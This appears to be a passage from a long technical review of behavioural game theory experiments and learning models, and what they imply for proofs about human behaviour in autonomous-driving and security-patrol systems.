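The bound is never zero, however much the action harms the person who takes it, so a proof based on the logit rule can limit how often something happens but cannot rule it out. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding about people. Goeree and colleagues explain that researchers need the assumption because, without it, a single observed choice with a predicted probability of zero would make the whole data set impossible under the model.

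The table shows the bound for one encounter and the chance of at least one mistake in 100 independent encounters. The last two columns show what happens if the true λ is half the engineer's estimate.

| Estimated λΔ | Mistake in one encounter | At least one in 100 | One encounter, true λ half as large | At least one in 100, true λ half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 99% | 18% | Over 99.9% |
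| 5 | 0.67% | 49% | 7.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.45% | 0.67% | 49% |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 0.06% | 5% |

Overestimating λ does more damage when the guarantee is stronger. Halving λ makes mistakes about four times as frequent at λΔ = 3 and almost 150 times as frequent at λΔ = 10. The fitted precision varied by a factor of 15 across three sets of similar games, so a twofold error seems quite possible. Some researchers try to reduce this error by estimating a driver's precision while she is driving.

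The average λΔ can be correct and still lead to an underestimate of the mistake rate. Suppose half the drivers have λΔ = 2 and the other half have λΔ = 4. If every driver had the average value of 3, the mistake rate would be 4.7%, but the true rate is 6.9%, because the careless drivers add more mistakes than the careful ones remove. Mistakes by the same driver are also not independent, so people who meet the same careless driver every day face a much higher risk than 4.7%.

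The total probability of harm also depends on how many harmful actions the model includes, because the bound applies to each action separately. If there are ten harmful actions and each lowers the person's payoff by Δ, the model allows a total probability of 10/(10 + exp(λΔ)), which is 33% when λΔ = 3. An engineer who models "brakes too late" as ten different delays will therefore predict far more accidents than one who models it as a single action, although the drivers are the same. This happens because the model treats the disturbances to similar actions as independent.

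Very small probabilities are also almost impossible to check in a laboratory. With 25 people in each role, an experiment cannot distinguish a mistake rate of 1% from one of 0.01%. To confirm the table's rate of 0.0045% with 95% confidence, researchers would have to observe about 66,000 encounters without a mistake. Until someone does so, the figure depends on the shape of the logit formula in a range with no data.

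Guarantees about averages are much less sensitive to λ. In the merging game, the car does better on average by merging than by waiting if the driver fails to brake less than 2/13 of the time. Failing to brake lowers her payoff by 12, so the engineer can guarantee this by showing that λ is above 0.14. To guarantee fewer than one collision in 100,000 merges, the engineer would have to show that λ is at least 0.96.

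## Thousands of one-shot games: which model predicts people best?

Most of the experiments so far used a few games that researchers had chosen to make a point. A model can fit those games well and still fail on others. To compare models across more games, researchers have pooled old experiments and used computers to generate many new ones.

### 2,416 games without feedback

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used a program to fill two-by-two tables with random payoffs from 1 to 50 points, with each point worth one cent. They kept 1,208 games and counted each twice, once from each player's side, for a total of 2,416.

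Of the 4,900 people recruited in the United States through an online platform, 4,673 finished. Each played 20 games, with a new opponent every time, and got no feedback until the end. All 93,460 choices, about 39 per game, are therefore initial play.

Many randomly generated games are easy because one action is always best, so Zhu and colleagues included fewer of them. They left out games whose only equilibrium involves randomising, so the results don't cover games like matching pennies, which have been some of the hardest tests of quantal response equilibrium.

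### Completeness

Zhu and colleagues scored each model by its completeness, the share of the predictable variation in people's choices that it captures. Guessing 50–50 in every game scores 0%, and a neural network that learned from the payoffs and choices in most of the games and then predicted the rest scores 100%. The network has no game theory built in, so it can pick up patterns that no existing theory describes.

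If E is the average squared error in the predicted share of people choosing an action, then

completeness = (E for guessing − E for the model) / (E for guessing − E for the network).

The error is 0.0875 for guessing and 0.0073 for the network. A level-1 model with noise and risk aversion has an error of 0.0218, so its completeness is (0.0875 − 0.0218)/(0.0875 − 0.0073), or 82%. Zhu and colleagues average this figure with the completeness calculated in the same way from R², the share of variation that a model explains.

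A completeness of 97% doesn't mean a model is right about 97% of people. The last column of the table shows the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the average squared error in Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

| Model | What varies from game to game | Completeness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 guess | Nothing | 0% | 29.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 22% | 40.3 |
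| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | Nothing | 82% | 14.8 |
| Level 2, also allowing wrong beliefs about others' noise | Nothing | 86% | 13.5 |
| Quantal response equilibrium with the same additions | Nothing | 86% | 13.5 |
| Level 2 with the same additions | Own precision and beliefs about others' precision | 96% | 10.4 |
| Mixture of levels with the same additions | Both precisions and the mix of levels | 97% | 9.8 |
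| Neural network | Everything | 100% | 8.5 |

Nash equilibrium had a larger squared error than guessing, so Zhu and colleagues scored it on R² alone. (The preprint gives its completeness as 24%.) Equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same action, which beats a 50–50 guess only if more than three-quarters of people do.

More than half of the network's average squared error of 0.0073 is unavoidable, because with about 39 choices per game, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.004. A better model could therefore improve only slightly on the network's predictions for these games.

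Level-k and quantal response equilibrium explain behaviour differently, but they predicted it about equally well once both allowed for risk aversion and mistaken beliefs about noise. Letting precision vary between games improved predictions much more than switching from one model to the other. When precision varies, a neural network sets it from each game's payoffs, and the behavioural model then predicts the choice. Letting only the player's own precision vary raised the level-2 model's completeness from 86% to 94%.

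### People are noisier in harder games

Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of a game that make people less precise. One is how hard it is to compare the two actions. In one of their games, action A pays 17 or 30 points, depending on what the opponent does, and action B pays 34 or 15. Against a random opponent, B pays one point more on average, but a player has to weigh a gain of 17 against a loss of 15 to see this. If B paid 18 or 31 instead, its average advantage would be the same but obvious.

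They measure this difficulty with excess dissimilarity, which is the average gap between the two actions' payoffs minus the gap between their average payoffs. It is 16 − 1 = 15 in the first case and 1 − 1 = 0 in the second.

A regression combined this measure with other features into a complexity index, and a higher index predicts lower precision. The index is higher in games where reaching an equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning, and lower in games where an equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff.

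The index also rises when the player's own payoffs are larger or more spread out. This is another reason to doubt that higher stakes reduce mistakes as much as a fixed λ implies. But the largest payoff in these games was 50 cents, so we can't tell from them how far this pattern continues as payoffs grow.

For a second experiment, whose plan they published in advance, Zhu and colleagues generated 500 new games, and 1,008 people completed the study. After each choice, participants rated how certain they were that it was their best decision. In games with a higher index, people took longer, felt less certain, and responded less to differences in expected payoff. But the index's correlations with time and uncertainty were only 0.23 and 0.24, and it explains just a third of the variation in fitted precision between games.

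The models fitted to the first experiment also predicted choices in the new games well. The typical error was 9.0 percentage points for the most flexible behavioural model and 14.2 for the fixed level-1 model. The same program generated both sets of games, so this result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict choices in other kinds of games.

### Ten older experiments, pooled

In an earlier comparison, *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) combined ten data sets of games from many researchers, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices in total. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on the others.

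In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore had to assume that people sometimes choose at random in order to score Nash equilibrium at all. In the best fit, random choice accounted for well over half of the prediction.

Models based on noise predicted better in five of the data sets, and models based on limited reasoning predicted better in five others, including the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which combines the two, was the best overall. In this model, players reason for at most two steps and respond noisily at each step.

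The fitted parameters differed considerably between data sets, but the pooled data gave a narrow range for each parameter. An engineer who saw only the pooled estimate might think researchers knew people's precision accurately, when they had only measured an average across different experiments.

The pooled estimate also puts 32% of people at level 0. If they choose at random between two actions, they will pick the worse one half the time, however bad it is, so the overall mistake rate can never fall below 16%. The ordinary logit rule has no such floor. Wright and Leyton-Brown think researchers should take non-strategic play seriously, though they accept that a high share of level-0 players may mean the model is wrong.

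Kneeland's ring games suggest that the 32% rate of random play does not apply everywhere. If 32% of her volunteers had chosen at random among player 4's three actions, at least 21% of all choices made as player 4 would have been dominated, but only 2.6% were.

### Games designed to make a model fail

In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) looked for games that a good model would get wrong. The games had three actions per player, and they tried to predict only the most popular action. They started with a risk-averse level-1 model, which did well on games from earlier experiments and even better on 200 games with random payoffs.

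They then trained an algorithm to estimate how often people would choose the action this model predicts. They generated more games at random and kept 200 for which the estimate was below half. When people played these games, the model predicted their choices little better than guessing would.

| Rule for predicting the most popular action | 86 laboratory games | 200 random games | 200 games designed to defeat level 1 |
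|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nash equilibrium, picking at random if there are several | 42% | 57% | 43% |
| Level 1 | 72% | 87% | 36% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 38% |

One of the designed games shows what went wrong. The table gives a player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same choice.

| Player's action | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 | Other chooses 3 | Average | Share who chose it |
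|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 72% |
| 2 | 80 | 55 | 37 | 57.3 | 28% |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 70 | 35 | 0% |

Action 2 has the highest average payoff, so the level-1 model predicts it. But most people chose action 1, which gives each player 90 if both choose it. That outcome is the best in the table for either player and is also a Nash equilibrium. A rule that predicts the equilibrium that is best for both players was right 65% of the time in the designed games, but only 38% of the time in the laboratory games.

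Changing the games seems to matter more than changing the participants. The participants in the laboratory games were mostly students, while Fudenberg and Liang recruited online workers for the new games. When online workers played the laboratory games, the level-1 model's accuracy was 68%, close to the original 72%.

A hybrid model uses features of each game to choose between the level-1 rule and the equilibrium rule. It was right in 79% of all games, compared with 68% for risk-averse level 1 and 56% for the equilibrium rule. It was trained to make this choice on examples of all three kinds of games, so its accuracy on a fourth kind is unknown.

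Researchers have also started to use language models to write behavioural models. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.0 wrote short Python programs to reproduce the strategies that pairs of people had developed. On a measure of how well a program matches a pair's choices, its best programs scored 0.40 for the first block of play and 0.68 for the second. Programs by human annotators averaged 0.35 and 0.56. The comparison favours the language model, because the researchers picked its best program for each block using the same choices the programs were meant to match. An engineer can check such a program line by line, which is harder with a neural network. However, the scores don't show that the program would predict the pair's behaviour in a new situation.

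### Fitting a human model for a proof

An engineer who takes λ from one game and uses it in another assumes that λ is the same in both, which these experiments contradict. The engineer could instead fit the model to people in the situation where the system will operate, or give λ a range and require the proof to hold for every value in it.

Suppose a fleet of merging cars meets three traffic conditions equally often, and drivers' precision is 1.5 in the easiest, 1 in the middle one and 0.5 in the hardest. Failing to brake lowers a driver's payoff by 12 in all three. The logit rule then gives these rates:

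| Condition | Precision (λ) | Failures to brake per million merges |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| Medium | 1 | 6 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 2,473 |
| Actual average | – | 826 |

As with a mix of careful and careless drivers, using the average precision gives too low a failure rate, 6 per million merges instead of 826. Almost all of the 826 happen in the hard condition, so measurements should concentrate on the situations where people find it hardest to see their best action. The complexity index suggests what to look for, but an engineer can't calculate it for a motorway because it requires a two-by-two table of payoffs.

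The worst case can occur above the lowest precision. If a driver's best action is itself dangerous for the system, a more precise driver will choose it more often, so the engineer has to check the whole range. Even then, the proof assumes that the logit formula is right, and Fudenberg and Liang's designed games show how badly a fixed formula can predict once the games change. Engineers could copy their method by searching for situations where the human model is likely to fail and testing people in them before relying on the proof.

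Even the best of these models is too inaccurate to support a claim about rare events. With a typical error of about 10 percentage points, it can predict what most people will do, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred.

The experiments also gave people little reason to be careful. Zhu and colleagues paid a bonus for only one of the 20 games, so a 10-cent mistake lowered a participant's expected earnings by half a cent. Outside these experiments, people may take more care when a mistake could injure them, but their choices are also much less clear than a table with four cells. Zhu and colleagues, like Fudenberg and Liang, modelled groups rather than individuals, so their results can't show whether a 10% mistake rate comes from everyone making occasional mistakes or from a few people who get it wrong every time.

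## Repeated play: does experience bring people to equilibrium?

Defenders of equilibrium can accept nearly everything one-shot experiments show about initial play, because they claim only that people reach equilibrium after playing the same game many times and seeing the results. If they are right, a proof that assumes equilibrium could still apply to experienced users.

The claim that experience brings people to equilibrium has two versions, depending on whether people keep the same partner. A player who meets a new partner each time can learn what people usually do but cannot reward or punish anyone, so the prediction is still the equilibrium of the single game. With the same partner, each choice can affect what the partner does later, so the whole series is one larger game, often with more equilibria.

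### A centipede game played 100 times

Nagel and Tang (1998), in *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, had 60 people in Bonn play a twelve-move centipede game for 100 rounds, which gave them a long time to reach equilibrium. They played in groups of twelve with randomly changing partners. Both players chose in advance the move at which they would take the money. Player A could pick any odd number up to 13 and player B any even number up to 14, where 13 and 14 meant never taking. The lower number ended the game, and whoever chose it got about 80% of the pot. For example, if A chose 9 and B chose 10, A got 64 points and B got 16. If B chose 8 instead, B got 45 and A got 11.

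In equilibrium, A chooses 1 and B chooses 2, and they share 5 points. Over the 100 rounds, A players chose 1 only 0.5% of the time and B players chose 2 only 0.9% of the time. Most choices were between 7 and 10. Choices drifted slightly downwards in one of the five groups, but no group moved clearly towards equilibrium. The economist Klaus Zauner had predicted from earlier data that play would reach equilibrium after about 80 rounds.

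The players did respond to experience, but in both directions. The table shows what A players did after choosing 9.

| Result of choosing 9 | Chose lower next time | Chose 9 again | Chose higher next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the lower number and got the larger share | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| Had the higher number and got the smaller share | 38% | 48% | 13% |

The player with the lower number knows that taking earlier would have paid less and that waiting might have paid more. The player with the higher number knows that taking just before the other player would have been better. Nagel and Tang found that nearly everyone tended to adjust accordingly, waiting longer after having the lower number and taking earlier after having the higher one. These adjustments go in opposite directions, so play can stay in the middle indefinitely.

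The A players also had little to gain from choosing low numbers. An A player who always chose 11 would have earned about 39 points a round against the B players' choices, pooled over all rounds. Always choosing 9 would have earned about 38, and always making the equilibrium choice would have earned 4.

Experience has more effect when waiting doesn't increase the pot. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that people moved closer to equilibrium with practice in the constant-total centipede game.

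### Three learning rules

A learning model is a rule for updating a player's choice probabilities after each round. In reinforcement learning, which Erev and Roth (1998) applied to a range of games in *Predicting How People Play Games*, people repeat what has paid well. They don't need to know the rules of the game or think about the other players. In Nagel and Tang's version, each action a has a weight M(a), which changes after every round to

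φM(a) + the payoff just earned, if the player chose a, and φM(a) otherwise.

φ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the past the player retains. The player chooses each action with probability equal to its share of the total weight.

Suppose an A player starts with a weight of 50 on each of the seven numbers, and φ is 0.9. In round 1 she chooses 9 and has the lower number, so she earns 64. The weight on 9 becomes 0.9 × 50 + 64 = 109, and the other weights fall to 45. In round 2 she chooses 9 again, but her partner chooses 8, so she earns only 11. The weight on 9 becomes 0.9 × 109 + 11 = 109.1, and the others fall to 40.5.

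| | Weight on 9 | Weight on each other number | Probability of choosing 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 14.3% |
| After round 1 | 109 | 45 | 28.8% |
| After round 2 | 109.1 | 40.5 | 31.0% |

The second round went badly, yet the rule makes her more likely to choose 9 again. Every payoff in this game is positive, so the rule always increases the probability of the action just taken. Real players in her position were much more likely to choose a lower number than a higher one, and a rule based only on earned payoffs cannot fully account for this.

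In belief learning, the player instead tracks what opponents do. She keeps a count for each opposing action, multiplies all the counts by φ after each round, and adds 1 to the count for the action she just saw. She treats each action's share of the total as its probability and chooses a best response, or a noisy best response. With φ = 1 she weighs all past rounds equally, which is called fictitious play. With φ = 0 she considers only the last round, so the A player above would respond to her partner's 8 with 7.

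Experience-weighted attraction combines the two approaches. Camerer and Ho (1999) introduced it in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*. Each action has an attraction A(a), and a separate number N measures how much experience the player has. After round t,

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1, and

A(a, t) = [φN(t − 1)A(a, t − 1) + w × π(a, t)] / N(t).

Here π(a, t) is what action a earned or would have earned in that round, and ρ sets how quickly old experience loses its influence. The weight w is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for the others. The attractions then determine choice probabilities, usually through the logit rule. With δ = 0, players learn only from payoffs they received, and setting ρ = 0 as well gives a form of reinforcement learning. With δ = 1 and ρ = φ, the attractions are the expected payoffs of a belief learner. Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ were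 generally around 0.5, so people seemed to weight payoffs they could have received about half as much as those they did receive.

This rule is hard to apply when people can't see what they missed. In the centipede game, the player who chose the lower number never learns how much longer her partner would have waited. The only missed payoffs she knows are those from taking earlier, which are all worse. If the model counts only these, it predicts that players who take first will choose lower numbers next time, but they actually chose higher ones.

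Nagel and Tang scored several models by how closely each predicted a player's next choice. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction that assigns probability 1 to the wrong action scores 2.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.99 |
| Fictitious play | 1.32 |
| Random choice | 0.86 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.79 |
| Basic reinforcement | 0.57 |
| The player's own average choices over all 100 rounds | 0.54 |

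Fictitious play does badly partly because it predicts a single action each time, and partly because it predicts steady movement towards equilibrium, which didn't happen. Reinforcement does almost as well as a benchmark that uses each player's choices from the whole session. But each of its scored predictions uses the player's actual choices up to the previous round, so the score doesn't show that the model could forecast a session in advance. When Nagel and Tang ran the model from the start without those choices, it followed the general trend but changed too slowly. A verifier needs a forecast made without such data, since nobody has yet observed the users of a new system.

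### A prisoner's dilemma with a known end

If the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, backward induction predicts that they never cooperate, even though both would earn more by cooperating. Cooperating in the last round gains them nothing, so they both defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

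*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) tested whether people learn this. Students played up to 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds each, changing partners after each game. Each player earned 51 if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator 5 with the "difficult" payoffs. With the "easy" payoffs, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22.

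To predict where cooperation would start, Embrey and colleagues compared two strategies. One always defects, and the other cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector. If p is the chance that the partner starts by cooperating, the two strategies have equal expected payoffs over H rounds when

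pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g), so p = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

A player who thinks the chance of cooperation is above this break-even belief should start by cooperating. The break-even belief is the same for eight rounds of the difficult game as for four rounds of the easy one, so Embrey and colleagues could separate the value of cooperating from the number of steps of backward induction.

| Game | Break-even belief | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
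|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

The two games with the same break-even belief did not differ significantly in first-round cooperation. Longer games therefore seem to produce more cooperation because cooperating is worth more in them, not because people have trouble reasoning back through more rounds.

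In the easy eight-round game, cooperation became more common at the start and rarer at the end. Embrey and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of learning. At first, many people switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settled on threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates up to a certain round as long as the partner does and defects from then on. The share of play consistent with such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last, which reduced early defections. But the best response to a partner who will defect in round 7 is to defect in round 6, so the thresholds slowly moved earlier. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of first defection moved earlier by about one round every ten games.

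Thirty games are too few to show where cooperation would settle, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a belief-learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. After 1,000 games of the easy eight-round game, more than 80% of the simulated players still cooperated in the first round, although the rate was slowly falling. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. When they gave the simulated learners from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. The payoffs therefore explain the difference in speed better than differences in how the students learned. The simulations assume that people keep learning in the same way for far longer than anyone has observed.

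### When nobody knows which round is the last

Many relationships have no known last round. To reproduce this in a laboratory, experimenters end the game at random after each round, with a probability the players know. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium even for selfish players. If c is the chance of another round, cooperating with a partner who will never forgive a defection is worth 1 + c + c² + …, or 1/(1 − c). Defecting immediately is worth 1 + g and nothing afterwards. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if

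c ≥ g / (1 + g).

Always defecting is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium people will learn. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students each play 23 to 77 repeated games, with a new partner for each game. They varied c and the payoff for mutual cooperation, and kept the payoff for mutual defection at 25.

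| Chance of another round | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Break-even belief | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

People responded weakly to these differences in the first game, and the groups separated only with experience. People learned to defect where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and where it could, they learned to cooperate reliably only if the break-even belief was very low. Groups with the same payoffs could also move in opposite directions. In the three conditions with a break-even belief below 50%, cooperation was higher in the last game than in the first in six sessions and lower in three. People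 were more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, which may have helped small early differences grow.

A later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), found the same pattern among 2,415 people in 15 papers. By the seventh repeated game, first-round cooperation was 14% where cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 49% where it could. The 49% is an average over conditions in which cooperation ranged from very low to very high. The break-even belief explains much of this variation, but Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko think it is still unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games.

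Learning models can predict some of these results. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (2024), Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used a model in which experience affects only the first round of each repeated game and later choices depend on the previous round. It predicted cooperation in data not used to fit it at least as well as more complicated models and machine learning did. Erev and Roth studied games whose only equilibrium involves randomising, and simulated each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. Even a one-parameter reinforcement model predicted play better than equilibrium did. In both cases the new games closely resembled the ones used for fitting, so neither result shows that a learning rule fitted to laboratory games would predict how drivers learn.

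Repeated interaction also makes rational verification harder. If players care enough about the future, an equilibrium can produce any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than their security level. A proof about every equilibrium must therefore cover a very wide range of behaviour. Assuming that people have learned an equilibrium rules out little behaviour unless the designers also know which equilibrium it is.

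### No-regret learning

A weaker assumption is that people eventually do at least as well as they would have done with any single fixed action. A player's regret after T rounds is

R = maxₐ (1/T) Σ u(a, others' actions in round t) − (1/T) Σ u(actual actions in round t),

where both sums run over the T rounds. The first term is the average payoff of the best fixed action against what the others really did. A learning rule is called no-regret if R shrinks to zero or below as T grows, whatever the others do. Such rules exist, and they don't require a player to know the others' payoffs.

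If every player's regret vanishes, the overall record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The result follows directly from the definition because, if we use the observed frequency of each combination as its probability, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret.

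Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose two drivers meet every day at a one-lane bridge. Going while the other waits is worth 3, and waiting while the other goes is worth 1. If both wait they get 0, and if both go they get −10. Drivers who take turns average 2 each. Always going would have averaged −3.5 and always waiting 0.5, so neither driver has any regret. No Nash equilibrium of the single encounter produces this turn-taking, because in each one either the same driver always goes first or both randomise and sometimes crash.

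In the merging game, low regret limits how often collisions happen. The attentive plan is never worse for the driver than any other plan, and it is better by 12 whenever the car merges and she would otherwise hold her speed. If her average regret is at most ε, at most ε/12 of her encounters can end in a collision. An average regret of 0.12 would allow up to 100 collisions in 10,000 encounters. If regret goes to zero, so does the share of encounters that end in a collision, but the proof doesn't show that collisions stop.

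Only some people come close to this condition. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) reports an advertising auction in which players with high values for the advertisements minimised regret, while those with low values bid significantly too much. In Nagel and Tang's centipede game, the pooled choices imply that players earned roughly 85% of what they would have earned by always choosing the best single number. The estimate is rough because the best number differed between sessions.

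People can also have good reasons to accept regret. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, when mutual cooperation earns each student 40 points, two students who always cooperate each have a regret of 10 points per round, because defecting against a cooperator earns 50. But regret is calculated as if the partner would have gone on cooperating. If both had defected to avoid regret, each would have earned 25 per round. So no-regret is a more sensible assumption when people face a changing crowd than when they deal with one partner who remembers what they did.

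### When has play settled?

For a claim about average behaviour, it is reasonable to assume that play has settled if people have faced the same situation many times, can see how their choices turned out, and no longer change what they do. An engineer can check the last condition, but needs more than an average to do so. In the easy eight-round game, people came to cooperate more at the start of each game and less at the end. These changes offset each other, so the average round of first defection was 5.3 in both halves of the experiment.

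Behaviour can also become stable without reaching equilibrium. After about 50 rounds, Nagel and Tang's players mostly repeated their previous choice, though they were still far from equilibrium. It is safer to assume that people will keep behaving as researchers have measured, with the range of error that the measurements support.

That assumption doesn't apply to first encounters, and a system in public use always has some new users. It also doesn't apply to rare emergencies. If a driver meets a fleet car once a day and one encounter in 10,000 is an emergency, she will wait 27 years on average for her first one. She could learn from other people's accidents or from training, but the experiments on repeated play didn't test either.

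A software update can make earlier experience misleading. Suppose a driver has seen the fleet's cars wait 200 times. The effort of watching them lowers her payoff by 0.12, and failing to brake for a merging car lowers it by 12, so watching is worthwhile only if she thinks the car merges more than 1% of the time. Then an update makes the cars merge. Under fictitious play, she would fail to watch for the first three merges, because two merges in 202 encounters is under 1%. With φ = 0.9, she would start watching after the first merge. A real driver would probably learn at least that fast from a collision or a near miss, but the specification has to hold for the first merge too.

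## Security patrols: guarantees tested against human attackers

Some guarantees hold however badly people play. The simplest come from zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

### A guarantee without a model of the opponent

A night guard can watch either an office that holds $300 or a shop that holds $100. A thief enters one of the rooms and takes the money unless the guard is there. The table shows the guard's payoff, and the thief's payoff is the same amount with the opposite sign.

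| | Thief enters the office | Thief enters the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches the office | $0 | −$100 |
| Guard watches the shop | −$300 | $0 |

If the guard always watches the office, a thief who knows this takes $100 from the shop every night. The guard does better by choosing at random each night, with a 3/4 chance of watching the office. A thief who enters the office then takes $300 with probability 1/4, and one who enters the shop takes $100 with probability 3/4. Either way, the guard loses $75 on average.

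She therefore loses $75 on average whatever the thief does. Let q be the probability that he enters the office tonight, whether he worked it out carefully or tossed a coin. Her expected payoff is −75q − 75(1 − q), which is −75 for every q. The same proof works in larger games. If a random strategy x gives a player an expected payoff u(x, j) of at least v against each action j, then against an opponent who chooses the actions with any probabilities qⱼ,

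Σ qⱼu(x, j) ≥ Σ qⱼv = v.

The highest such v is the player's security level, and a strategy that achieves it is a maximin strategy. The proof requires no assumptions about rationality or about what the opponent wants.

In a zero-sum game, a maximin strategy is also the best choice against a perfectly rational opponent. A thief who enters the office one night in four holds the guard to −$75 whichever room she watches, so no other schedule can guarantee her more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the most one player can guarantee herself always equals the least her opponent can hold her to, so a maximin strategy is also called a minimax strategy. The thief's mistakes can only help the guard. If a third room held $20 and she never watched it, a thief who went there would cost her $20 instead of $75.

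The proof does assume that the thief doesn't learn which room the guard will watch tonight, and that she chooses rooms truly at random, in the right proportions. The guarantee covers only her average loss, so she can still lose $300 on any one night.

### People are poor randomisers

In 1987, Barry O'Neill published an experiment on whether people mix their choices as the theory prescribes. In his game, two players each show an ace, a two, a three or a joker at the same time. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show two different number cards, with the ace counting as a number. Otherwise the second player wins. In equilibrium, each player shows the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of the rounds. O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each, and the overall results came close to these figures.

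James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and rejected the claim that the players followed the minimax strategy. Many players' choices depended on earlier rounds, so an observant opponent could have partly predicted them. The overall win rate is a weak test, because if either player mixes in the right proportions, the first player wins 40% of the time whatever the other does.

For the same reason, bad mixing by an opponent doesn't harm the guarantee. A computer that shows the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time gets its equilibrium win rate whether its opponent always shows the ace or follows an elaborate superstition. Bad mixing does harm only when it's by the side that relies on the guarantee. A guard who picks her own rooms will probably fall into patterns, so a computer should draw the schedule at random.

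However, a computer that plays this way in O'Neill's game also gains nothing from its opponent's patterns. A strategy designed to exploit mistakes can win more, but it offers less protection. Milec and colleagues measured this trade-off in a version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. An approximate equilibrium strategy earned 1.19 more than the value of the game against a simulated quantal opponent and could lose 0.12 against a perfect one. A strategy trained against a mixture of the two opponents earned 2.41 more than the value against the quantal opponent but could lose 3.85 against the perfect one.

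### When attackers and defenders value targets differently

An airport attacker and the police may rank the targets differently, so the game is usually not zero-sum. Researchers model it as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a random patrol schedule. Before choosing a target, the attacker observes the probabilities but not where the guards will be on the day. The standard solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker chooses a best response and breaks any tie in the defender's favour.

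Suppose one guard protects two targets. If the attacker chooses the guarded target, both sides get 0. The table shows invented payoffs for an attack on an unguarded target.

| Target | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 6 | −10 |
| Warehouse | 4 | −1 |

Let x be the probability that the guard is at the terminal. The attacker's expected payoff is 6(1 − x) at the terminal and 4x at the warehouse, and these are equal at x = 0.6. The defender would much rather lose the warehouse than the terminal, so her best schedule is x = 0.6, which guards the terminal just enough that the attacker does not prefer it and leaves the rest of the guard's time for the warehouse. The attacker is then indifferent and, by assumption, picks the warehouse, so the defender's expected payoff is −0.6.

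If he picks the terminal instead, she expects −4, while his own expected payoff stays the same. The usual answer is to break the tie by moving the guard slightly. At x = 0.61, the attacker expects 2.44 from the warehouse and 2.34 from the terminal, so a perfect attacker chooses the warehouse. But an attacker who misjudges this difference of 0.10 and chooses the terminal lowers the defender's payoff from −0.61 to −3.9.

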